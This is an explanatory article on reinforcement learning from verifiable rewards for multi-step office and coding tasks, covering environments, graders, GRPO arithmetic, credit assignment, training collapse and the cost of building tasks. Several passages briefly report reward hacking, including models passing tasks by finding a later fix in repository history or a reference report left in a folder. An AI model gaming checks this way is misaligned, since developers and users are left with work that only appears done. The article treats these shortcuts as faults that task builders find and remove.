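# Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards for multi-step workflows: scaling, labelling costs and limits

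## How training on checkable multi-step tasks works

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training large language models. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. RLVR is part of post-training, which developers do after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the de facto new major stage of training in 2025, in a review of that year quoted in Willison (2025).

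Developers first applied the method to mathematics and programming puzzles, because a program can easily check the answers. They have since extended it to multi-step tasks, such as fixing a bug in a software repository or assembling a document from records in several applications. In these tasks, the model has to act, read the result and act again, often dozens of times, before it produces anything that can be scored.

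### One office task, from instruction to score

Suppose a finance department needs a monthly refund report. Customers request refunds by email, an order database records what the company refunded, and an employee reconciles the two in a spreadsheet. To train a model on this job, a developer first builds an environment, which is software containing copies of the mailbox and order database, a spreadsheet program, a folder for files, and the actions the model can take (search the mail, run a query, fill a cell, save). The developer then writes a task with an instruction and a grader. The instruction is to list every order refunded in March with its amount, add a total, flag refunds above 500 euros for approval, and save the file under a given name. The grader is a program that then checks whether the file exists with the required columns, lists exactly the right orders, has a total that matches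 the database, and has correct approval flags on the listed refunds.

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI, define the terms similarly but warn that usage varies. Some people use "environment" to mean a single software container with one task, while others use it to mean a collection of containers. Barber and Denain's examples include a software repository with a failing test suite, an Airbnb clone in which the model looks for the cheapest two-bedroom flat, and an Excel clone in which it builds a pivot table. One office-style environment may serve hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often serves only one because setting up another repository takes little work.

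A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. The model reads the instruction, then writes some reasoning and an action, such as searching the mailbox for the word "refund". The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads. The model then writes its next action based on those results. If a database query fails because the model guessed a column name wrong, the harness adds the error message to the text too, and the model can try again. The rollout ends when the model declares the task done or uses up its interaction budget, the maximum number of turns it may take.

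*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated applications. The model had up to 30 turns per rollout in training and 50 in evaluation. The harness ran any Python code in each turn and returned the output or the error trace. The model failed the task if it reached the turn limit or filled its context of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) before marking the task as complete, even if it had done some of the steps correctly.

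Training needs many attempts from the same starting point, which some software doesn't allow. Karpathy named three conditions in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted: the environment has to be resettable, efficient and rewardable. A developer can reset a copied mailbox to its original state after every rollout, but can't unsend an email sent from the company's live mailbox. An efficient environment allows many attempts in a practical amount of time, which rules out a refund report that must wait a week for a supplier's reply. A task is rewardable if an automated process can score any attempt at it.

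### From score to weight update

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, give a compact formal version of the set-up. A rollout τ is the instruction u followed by alternating actions and observations, (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁) and so on. The model with weights θ is a "policy" π: it assigns a probability to each possible action a, given the instruction and the history s of everything done and seen so far. At the end the environment supplies a reward R(τ) between 0 and 1. Training looks for the weights that maximise the expected reward:

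J(θ) = E[R(τ)], averaged over rollouts τ that the model with weights θ produces

The policy-gradient method climbs this function in small steps. Its basic formula is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | u, sₜ; θ) ]

For each action in a rollout, the algorithm computes the change in the weights that would have made that action more probable. It multiplies this change by the reward for the whole rollout, averages over many rollouts, and moves the weights slightly in the resulting direction. The formula contains no derivative of the environment or the grader, so the mailbox, database and checks can be ordinary software.

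In this raw form the method is noisy. A mediocre rollout with a reward of 0.5 still pushes the weights towards its own actions, even on a task where the model usually scores 0.9. The usual cure is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the model would normally score on that task. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains a second network to supply the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) objects that this network is typically about as large as the model itself, and that it is hard to train when only the last token of an answer receives a score. Its alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), needs no second network. The model attempts the same task n times, and the algorithm compares each rollout with the others in the group. The advantage of rollout i, with reward rᵢ, is

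Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here are four rollouts of the refund task, scored first with partial credit (the share of checks passed) and then all-or-nothing.

| What happened in the rollout | Checks passed | Partial-credit reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct report | 4 of 4 | 1 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
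| Missed a small refund in a forwarded email; list and total wrong | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| List and total right; wrong columns, no approval flags | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Ran out of turns without saving a file | 0 of 4 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

With partial credit, the mean is 0.5. The squared distances from the mean are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125, so the standard deviation is about 0.354. The correct report is 0.5 above the mean, and dividing 0.5 by 0.354 gives 1.41. Software that uses n − 1 instead of n to compute the standard deviation would give 1.22, but the ordering would be the same. The update then makes the tokens of the correct report more likely and those of the unsaved one less likely, while the two half-right attempts have no effect.

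Every token the model writes in a rollout gets the same advantage. An unnecessary look through the spam folder gets +1.41 if the rollout ends in the correct report, while a good database query in the failed attempt gets −1.41. The hope is that, over many groups, useful actions turn up more often in good rollouts than in bad ones, though on long tasks this signal can be very weak. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to that update.

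Researchers disagree about which of the two kinds of reward in the table to use. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that partial credit can reinforce an approach that is wrong overall, so they train with all-or-nothing rewards. This makes the training signal spikier. They show that a single success among n rollouts receives an advantage of √(n − 1), which is 1.73 for four rollouts and nearly 3.9 for sixteen. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* uses partial credit in training and all-or-nothing scoring in evaluation.

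GRPO, as published in *DeepSeekMath*, adds two restraints, clipping and a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When an algorithm makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts, the model moves away from the version that generated them. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set band around its old value. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model. Developers set the penalty on it very differently. Its coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the same Chinese company. Pu and colleagues make only one update per batch, so clipping has no effect, and they rely on the divergence penalty to keep the model close to its starting point.

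The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens in each rollout before averaging over rollouts, so a token in a long rollout counts for less than one in a short rollout. Pu and colleagues think this gives too little weight to long attempts in which a model makes a mistake and recovers, so they weight every action token in the batch equally.

Much of the text in a rollout, such as the emails and database rows, does not come from the model. It sits in the same sequence of tokens as the model's own words, and training on all of it would teach the model to predict the contents of the order database. Training code therefore masks tool outputs from the loss, the quantity that the update reduces. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes software that feeds the whole sequence through the model once, reads off each token's log-probability, adds up those for the tokens the model wrote, and multiplies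 the sum by the advantage. The model can still see the masked text. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on a system that turns questions into database queries, stresses that later turns must still be able to use the rows that earlier queries returned.

*Search-R1* (2025), which trains models to answer questions using a search engine, compared training with and without masking the retrieved passages. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 0.431 across seven question sets with masking and about 0.343 without it. The comparison covers one model and one algorithm (PPO), but masking helped on all seven sets.

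Developers often call this kind of training "end-to-end", meaning that it optimises the whole rollout, from the first mailbox search to the saved file, against its final result, with no separate marks for the steps between. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a reward after each reasoning step, setting each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards from that point on. Step-by-step marking requires a way to grade an unfinished attempt, though, and a half-built refund report is harder to grade than a finished one. *Agent-R²* (2026), which trained a small model to produce office documents, left out penalties for failed tool calls to avoid pushing the model towards particular tools. A model trained "end-to-end" may also have had other training first. *Agent-R²* trained its model to imitate 3,000 expert examples before running GRPO on 1,000 other tasks.

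### Graders, and where "verifiable" becomes a matter of degree

The simplest grader compares an answer with a stored one. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a project on post-training open models, the grader for school mathematics checks whether the last number in the response matches the stored answer. *Search-R1* compares the two answers as strings. An office task can sometimes be graded this way too, if it is posed as a question such as "What did March refunds come to?", but the grader then doesn't check the report itself.

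A grader can check code more thoroughly by running it. *DeepSeek-R1* used a compiler and prepared test cases for competition problems. For repairs to a software repository, the grader typically runs two groups of unit tests, which are small programs that each test one piece of behaviour. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass.

A related approach checks the final state of the environment. AppWorld works this way, and so does the grader of the refund report. The model can open either the mailbox or the database first, as long as the right file with the right contents is there at the end. This suits office work, where there are usually many acceptable ways to reach a result.

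If the instruction also asks for a one-page summary explaining to the finance director why refunds rose in March, a test suite can't determine whether the explanation is good. Developers instead use a rubric, a list of specific criteria, and have a language model judge the attempt against it. They still use ordinary code wherever they can. The training environments of *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) use yes-or-no rubric items, with code checking database values and file formats and a model assessing the open-ended content. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) likewise sends each criterion of its office tasks to either a rule-based checker or a judging model. In *Agent-R²*, a single model, Qwen3.6-Plus, scores the finished files against a rubric and a set of reference files. A judge that could inspect the files with its own tools would have been too slow to use during training.

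"Verifiable" can be defined more or less strictly. *Tulu 3* requires a deterministic function that gives a fixed reward for a correct response and nothing otherwise. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses a looser definition, training against automatically checkable signals instead of models of human preference. A model that grades attempts against a rubric provides an automatic signal, but its judgement can be wrong. DeepSeek's researchers did not use any learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the task's author intended.

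How much this matters depends on the criterion. A judge has almost no room for interpretation when checking that "the total in the summary equals the total in the spreadsheet", but a great deal when deciding whether "the summary would be useful to a finance director". Stricter graders have the problem too, since a test suite covers only what its author thought to test. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions will pass a coding task's unit tests while some are plainly better engineered than others.

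Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* treats verifiability as a scale. His "law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train a model to do it. He divides verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely matches real quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. The refund total does well on nearly all of these, while the summary for the director falls short on agreement and on how closely a check can match real quality. The "law" is really a rule of thumb, but the list is useful for assessing any proposed task.

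### How it differs from imitation and from preference learning

Two older kinds of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, are still in wide use. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste as scored by a learned judge, and RLVR teaches judgment as scored by a program.

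In supervised fine-tuning, a person or a stronger model produces a good rollout of the refund task, and the model learns to reproduce it token by token. This requires no grader during training and only one good example per task, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts of differing quality. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore found imitation more practical where good examples are easy to get and reliable graders are not. However, the model practises on somebody else's behaviour and never has to recover from its own mistakes. DeepSeek's researchers add that human examples limit what a model can learn from them.

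In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and choose the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This method suits qualities like tone and helpfulness, which have no answer key. *Tulu 3* tried adding reward model scores to the verifiable reward and got noisier results than with the verifiable reward alone. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

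### From mathematics to office work

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, before the method became famous for training with automatically checked rewards. The rewards in that paper came from a trained reward model instead. The researchers sampled 64 answers per question, and a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) presented o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that o1's performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think per problem. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, but according to Barber and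 Denain, it trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers.

*Tulu 3* introduced the name two months later. It kept the mathematical objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verification function, while acknowledging that others had already done much the same for mathematics alone. It used PPO, not GRPO, on 29,946 prompts covering mathematics and precisely checkable instructions. The gains were modest. On school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model's stayed at 93.5%. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this stage as a small-scale run and a precursor of models such as DeepSeek-R1.

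*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, describes training a base model with reinforcement learning and no imitation. The training rewarded only correct final answers and adherence to a simple format, and used GRPO with 16 attempts per question. Over 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer and it began to check and revise its own work, though neither was rewarded directly. Its responses also mixed languages and were hard to read, so the released R1 model went through further stages, including supervised fine-tuning and preference-based rewards.

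Training then extended to tool use. In the training rollouts of *Search-R1* (March 2025), the model could query a search engine several times before answering. In software, SWE-RL rewarded a model for proposing code changes that resembled the real fix. The SWE-RL model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). By February 2026, the 14-billion-parameter model that Pu and colleagues trained on AppWorld through interaction alone was at the top of AppWorld's public leaderboard.

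Training extended to office work during 2026. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simulated online retailer from Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments. Domain experts designed the tasks, and annotators filled in the customers, orders and other records. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) applied end-to-end training to spreadsheets and raised a small model's first-attempt success rate on SpreadsheetBench from 12.0% to 23.4%. Barber and Denain's interviewees described such enterprise workflows as a major area of growth, with single tasks commonly selling for between $200 and $2,000. AI agents now do some of the work of building environments. For *MiMo-V2.6*, in October 2026, a planning agent laid out each workspace and decided what its files and databases should contain, and another agent explored the result and wrote the tasks. This process produced thousands of environments.

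## Calculations of how much a reward teaches on long tasks

Suppose the refund report takes 40 steps, the model gets each step right with probability 0.9, and the grader passes the report only if all 40 are right. If the steps are independent, the chance of a pass is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. With a probability of 0.99 per step, it would be 67%. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a theoretical paper that treats factory lines and AI reasoning as the same inspection problem, gives the example of a 100-step process with 99% accuracy per step. The process gets 99 steps right on average, but gets all 100 right only about 37% of the time.

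Treating steps as independent is a simplification that doesn't hold when the model can recover from errors. If the model noticed every mistake and could retry the step once with the same chance of success, each step would succeed 99% of the time, and the success rate for the whole task would rise from 1.5% to 67%. Errors also cluster. A refund missed in the mailbox makes both the list and the total wrong, so two failed checks may come from one mistake. The 1.5% figure illustrates how quickly success can fall as tasks get longer and isn't an estimate for any real task.

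### Groups with nothing to compare

A group in which every rollout earns the same reward adds nothing to a GRPO update. With a pass/fail reward, that happens when all the rollouts pass or all fail. If each of G rollouts passes independently with probability q, they all pass with probability q^G and all fail with probability (1 − q)^G. The chance that the group carries no signal is therefore

q^G + (1 − q)^G

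Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, call these "silent groups". Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, use the same formula to argue for partial credit. They work for Surge AI, which sells tasks, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

| Chance q that a rollout passes | Silent groups, G = 8 | Silent groups, G = 64 | Rollouts per useful group, G = 8 | Rollouts per useful group, G = 64 |
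|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | almost none | 8 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% | 14 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 4% | 24 | 66 |
| 0.015 | 89% | 38% | 70 | 103 |

At q = 0.015, roughly the rate for the 40-step report, a developer using groups of eight needs about 70 rollouts on average to get one group the model can learn from. Groups of 64 are useful much more often, but each takes eight times as many rollouts. Splitting 64 rollouts across eight tasks yields 0.9 useful groups on average, compared with 0.6 from using them all on one task. A large group gives a steadier baseline but doesn't produce successes any faster, since about one rollout in 67 passes either way. Rollouts from the same model also tend to fail in the same way. Emadi shows that if outcomes have a pairwise correlation of ρ, any number of rollouts is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, or ten when ρ is 0.1.

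Choosing tasks with a better q helps far more. Sha and colleagues prove that the squared advantages in a mixed group add up to the same total whether one rollout passed or half of them did. Difficulty therefore changes how often a task produces a mixed group, which happens most often at a 50% pass rate. A task the model passes 95% of the time is as wasteful as one it passes 5% of the time. This is one reason task builders have rules about pass rates.

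A model that gets each step right with probability 0.9 passes about half its attempts at a task of six or seven steps. At 0.95 it passes about half at 13 or 14 steps, and at 0.99 at about 69 steps. This suggests starting with short tasks and lengthening them as the model improves.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, found that a suitable mixture of lengths can do this without a schedule. They analysed a very simple transformer (the network design behind most language models) that already knows each operation and only has to learn to chain them. When only the final answer is rewarded, the gradient is exponentially small once the chain exceeds a critical length. Shorter problems in the training set supply a gradient until slightly longer ones become learnable, but large gaps between the lengths cause long plateaus. In the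 same model, supervised fine-tuning can learn beyond the critical length because it gives feedback at every step. This is an argument for some imitation before reinforcement learning on long tasks.

Silent groups waste a lot of computation even on short tasks. Sha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 250 mathematics problems in groups of eight, and 38% of the groups in the first ten updates were silent. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples more tasks until the batch is full. In their runs, DAPO generated 8,256 rollouts to get the 3,840 it used. They then had a smaller model attempt every problem 16 times before training, and used its success rates to pick problems of medium difficulty. This reduced the number of rollouts generated by 10.6% with the same final accuracy. However, the smaller model had to produce 4,000 answers to save about 875 rollouts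 per run, so the method makes most sense when a developer can reuse those answers.

Discarding a 40-step rollout would waste much more compute than discarding a mathematics answer. *Selective Rollout* therefore uses unfinished rollouts to predict which groups will provide no learning signal, and stops those groups early.

### Which step earned the reward

In a group with mixed rewards, the rewards show which rollouts did better but not which actions made them better. Identifying those actions is the credit-assignment problem, which GRPO relies on averaging over many rollouts to address.

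Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when this averaging succeeds, in a model that picks one skill from a fixed list at each step and trains only on passing rollouts. The answer depends on the ratio

P(pass, given that the model chose this step) / P(pass, given that it did not)

Training reinforces a step if its ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1. When the right steps have a clear advantage, the number of updates needed grows with the square of the number of steps. But a step's ratio depends on what the model does afterwards. Suppose the model handles database query results so badly that it passes more often by copying a total from an email. Querying the database has a ratio below 1, so training suppresses it even though it is the correct step. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a weak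 starting model can settle on the wrong steps in this way even when the right sequence is very simple.

Emadi is more pessimistic about long tasks. In *The Critical Horizon*, information about an early step fades by a constant factor with each later step, because later steps make a good start harder to tell from a bad one. For example, if 85% of the information survives each stage of a factory line, an inspector who tests 10,000 finished items can judge stages up to about 47 back from the end. Doubling the number of items adds only about four stages. The solution is to inspect the work at intermediate checkpoints, spaced evenly if the information fades at a constant rate.

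Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, had reached almost the opposite conclusion. They proved that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a polynomial factor in the length of the task. In their bound, doubling the length requires about eight times as many rollouts for the same guarantee, which is a large increase but not exponential growth.

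The main disagreement is about coverage, meaning how well the existing rollouts include the situations and actions that a better model would produce. Jia and colleagues assume that coverage stays reasonable. Emadi replies that it gets exponentially worse with length in the processes *The Critical Horizon* describes. Long office tasks look closer to Emadi's case if "situation" means everything in the model's context, because two rollouts that have diverged will rarely reach the same situation again. Coverage should be better if many different histories can be treated as the same state of the spreadsheet.

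### Finer rewards and what they need

In the 40-step example, the average rollout gets 90% of its steps right, but only 1.5% of rollouts pass. Partial credit lets training use the steps that failed rollouts got right. A rollout that meets 3 of 12 requirements scores 0.25 and one that meets 5 scores 0.42, so GRPO can rank them even if no rollout finishes the task. To give partial credit, the task's author has to split the task into requirements that a grader can check separately.

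The disadvantage of partial credit is that it adds up successes, while the finance department needs everything to be right. A report that meets 11 of 12 requirements may be useless. Emadi suggests starting with an additive reward, which is easier to learn from, and moving towards an all-or-nothing reward as the model improves.

Plain partial credit also lets a model break something old to gain something new. Mehta and colleagues, who used their reward to train a large coding model, prevent this with a gate:

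R = (share of requested checks passed) × (1 if all tests of existing behaviour still pass, otherwise 0)

A rollout that breaks any existing test scores 0, however many of the requested checks it passes. Passing all 12 checks but breaking 1 of 100 existing tests therefore scores lower than passing 3 checks and breaking nothing. An equivalent rule for the refund report would set the reward to 0 if the rollout made any change to the order database.

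The gate requires tests that check what must stay the same. Mehta and colleagues had these for their repository tasks but not for their command-line tasks, where the reward is plain partial credit. A gate can also bring back groups that provide no learning signal because every rollout gets the same score. If each rollout breaks something with probability 0.9, all eight rollouts in a group score zero 43% of the time.

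Another option is to reward the steps themselves, as *TRCA* (2026) does with rubrics. Rollouts with the same final outcome can then still receive different credit. This requires criteria for unfinished work and a judge to apply them throughout each rollout.

Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO) compares individual steps without a grader for steps. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) noticed that rollouts of the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. GiGPO groups the actions taken from that state and compares the final rewards that followed, each discounted by the number of steps still to come. It then adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

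One example comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one rollout, the model clicks on the wrong item, goes back, clicks on the right one and buys it. In another, it clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the item. With a discount of 0.9 per step and a purchase on the fourth step, the wrong click gets a credit of 0.73, the right click 0.9 and "next page" 0. GRPO would give the wrong click and the right click the same credit.

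With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO had a success rate of 67.4% on WebShop, compared with 56.8% for GRPO. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, its success rate was about 86%, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. These are averages over three runs. GiGPO's extra computation took about half a second of a six-minute iteration.

GiGPO needs states that recur. More than 65% of states did in ALFWorld, but a half-filled spreadsheet may never look exactly the same twice, and without matching states GiGPO reduces to GRPO. It also can't help when every rollout fails, because each step's credit still comes from the final outcome. *PGPO* (2026) identifies this as GiGPO's main gap.

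Some long tasks are hard because the model has to find several pieces of information before it can answer. *LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026) studied questions about documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. It proved that when only the answer is rewarded, the learning signal for selecting a passage is proportional to the chance that the model has also selected the other passages needed to make it useful. Suppose an answer needs five passages and the model picks each independently with probability 0.3. The other four are all present in only 0.8% of rollouts, so the model gets almost no signal to select the fifth.

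LongRLVR has the model list the passages it relies on before it answers, and gives it an extra reward for listing the right ones. Listing irrelevant passages reduces this reward, since otherwise the model could list everything. The model gets most of the extra reward only if its answer is also correct. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 88.9 on RULER-QA, a test of question answering over long texts, compared with 73.2 after training on answers alone. On the harder LongBench v2, it scored 46.5, compared with about 40.

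This approach requires marking the essential passages for every training question. Chen and colleagues had a large model generate and check 46,000 such questions. For the refund report, the task writer would have to list every email that mentions a refund, which is laborious unless the mailbox is invented.

### Why multi-turn runs collapse

Even when there is signal, models trained on multi-turn tasks often improve for a while and then collapse. In an early diagnosis of this problem, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small models with 16 rollouts for each starting position, using 0.5 billion parameters for three simple games and 3 billion for WebShop. In two of the games, the models improved and then collapsed, and their reasoning went from varied to repeating the same stock phrases. The paper calls this the "Echo Trap".

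The spread of rewards within groups often shrank before the average reward fell. In one run on Frozen Lake, a game of crossing slippery ice, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. The remedy was to train only on the starting positions with the most varied rewards. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of rollouts postponed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. WebShop training didn't collapse, possibly because the model was already fairly good at it, so the games may exaggerate the danger for office tasks.

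A year later, in *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) described a collapse that entropy, a measure of output variety that developers often track, does not detect. A model can keep producing varied reasoning for each task after that reasoning has stopped depending on the task. To detect this, the researchers tested how well reasoning could be matched to the prompt that produced it. One such measure had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while entropy's correlation was slightly negative.

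Their explanation is that silent groups can do harm as well as being wasteful. When rewards barely vary, the part of the update that comes from the task shrinks towards zero, but the penalties that developers add to keep the model close to its earlier version, or to keep its output varied, stay at full strength and push in the same way whatever the task is. A silent group therefore has no effect only in runs without such penalties. Filtering out low-variance tasks improved both performance and the link between task and reasoning.

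Bad credit assignment can also cause a decline. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a 3-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems with a code tool. The model kept calling the tool about as often, but more and more of its calls failed to run. If failed rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones, the total credit for tool calls is negative, even if most rollouts succeed. Retrying after errors makes this likely because it fills failed rollouts with calls, including good ones.

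Weighting all tokens equally made the problem worse by giving long failures more influence, which turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. Pu and colleagues chose equal weighting because it also gives long recoveries more influence. The proposed fix raises the advantages of tool-call tokens until their average is no longer negative, encourages tool use where it earned more than answering directly, and retrains the model on calls from successful rollouts. It improved the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.6 points.

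Other researchers trace instability to different causes. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) attributes it to updates that amplify the control tokens which structure tool calls, and finds that alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning is more stable than combining them in the same update. *RTPO* (2026) attributes it to a mismatch between the harness and the training code. The harness may shorten or summarise the history during a rollout to save computation, but the training code recomputes probabilities from the full history, so the update applies to a context that the model never received. All of these causes could affect the same long run.

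### What the generalisation bounds prove

High rewards on the training tasks don't guarantee success on new ones. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived a guarantee in July 2026. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true average reward ≥ measured average reward − Δ(1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of attempts measured on each prompt, Δ is the range of the reward, and C is the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the weights. The idea is that a change that takes few bits to describe can memorise little of the training set.

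The bound is vacuous for ordinary training, meaning that it guarantees no more than guessing would achieve. With 456,285 prompts (the size of the paper's mathematics set), 64 attempts on each and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 7 percentage points if the weight change fits into 5,000 bits, an illustrative figure. Multiplying the bits by 14,796, the average factor by which the paper's method shrinks a standard update, raises the penalty to more than 800 points on a 100-point scale.

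Zhu and colleagues train a model normally, teach its behaviour to a second copy that can change only in a few ways, and round off the result. The compressed 4-billion-parameter models kept 84–97% of the normally trained models' performance. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the starting model's and within 6–11% of the compressed models' measured accuracy.

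The proof assumes that the training prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive in use, and that the reward is a fixed, bounded function. It extends to multi-turn tasks when the environment is deterministic, because the whole rollout then depends only on the prompt, the weights and the random draws used to pick tokens. The paper's database model could run queries over up to five turns. The proof also covers random environments if their randomness can be written as noise that doesn't depend on the model.

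The proof does not cover live environments, because their behaviour can change between training and use. For example, if an online service later changes its search results, the rewards measured in training may no longer reflect how it behaves. A copied mailbox that resets after each rollout does meet the proof's conditions.

The small number of training tasks is a more immediate obstacle for office work. *Agent-R²* ran its reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks, and Mehta and colleagues used 1,700. With 1,000 tasks and the same 5,000-bit update, the penalty is well over 100 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Testing the finished model on 1,000 fresh tasks from the intended use works much better. A standard statistical bound then shows, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is no more than about 4 points below the measured one, and it requires no compression.

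### Why pass rates have to be measured

The no-signal formula uses each task's pass rate, which developers can find only by running the model. An average over the whole task set isn't enough. Suppose a model passes half of all its attempts on each of two task sets. In the first set, it has a 50% chance of passing each task, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts give no signal. In the second, it always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, so no group gives a signal. Pass rates also change during training, as tasks that were too hard become useful and then too easy.

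The calculations also count whatever the grader accepts as a success. A grader that accepts bad refund reports can produce as many mixed groups, and as strong a gradient, as one that rejects them. Pass rates on refund reports also can't show whether the training will help with expense claims, so that has to be tested in an experiment.

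## Interviews and price reports on the cost of tasks

Public information about what it costs to make a task comes mainly from interviews, vendors' own calculations and reports on companies' finances.

### The steps in making a task

Once engineers have built the software for the refund report, someone has to fill it with made-up customers whose emails are consistent with their orders. Someone also has to check the records, because an accidental duplicate refund would change the correct total.

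A person who knows the job then writes the instruction, a reference solution (here, a correct report) and the grader. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that software engineers build the environment, while finance professionals, doctors or lawyers design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward. Their contracts usually last at least three months. People still write most rubrics, though some companies are trying to use models instead. One founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and skill at prompting matter more for this work than expertise in machine learning.

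The developer next runs a model on the task many times. If every attempt fails, the task is either too hard for the model or broken. For example, the instruction might omit currency conversion while the grader accepts only amounts in euros. To find out, a second expert attempts the task without seeing the reference solution, which is called a blind solve. If the expert succeeds, the task is possible and may become useful once the model improves.

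A model can also pass a task without solving it. In coding tasks, it may search the repository's history for later versions that already contain the fix. In the refund task, it could find the author's own report in a forgotten folder. The author removes the shortcut, runs the model again and looks for the next one. A founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations".

Coding tasks can take less work to create because repositories already contain tests. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 proposed code changes and kept 21,336 usable tasks, or about 5%. Ordinary office work has no comparable supply of tests.

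### Who does the work

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments at the start of 2026. Almost all were very young, with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Some hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash. Others, including Mechanize, focus on software-engineering tasks.

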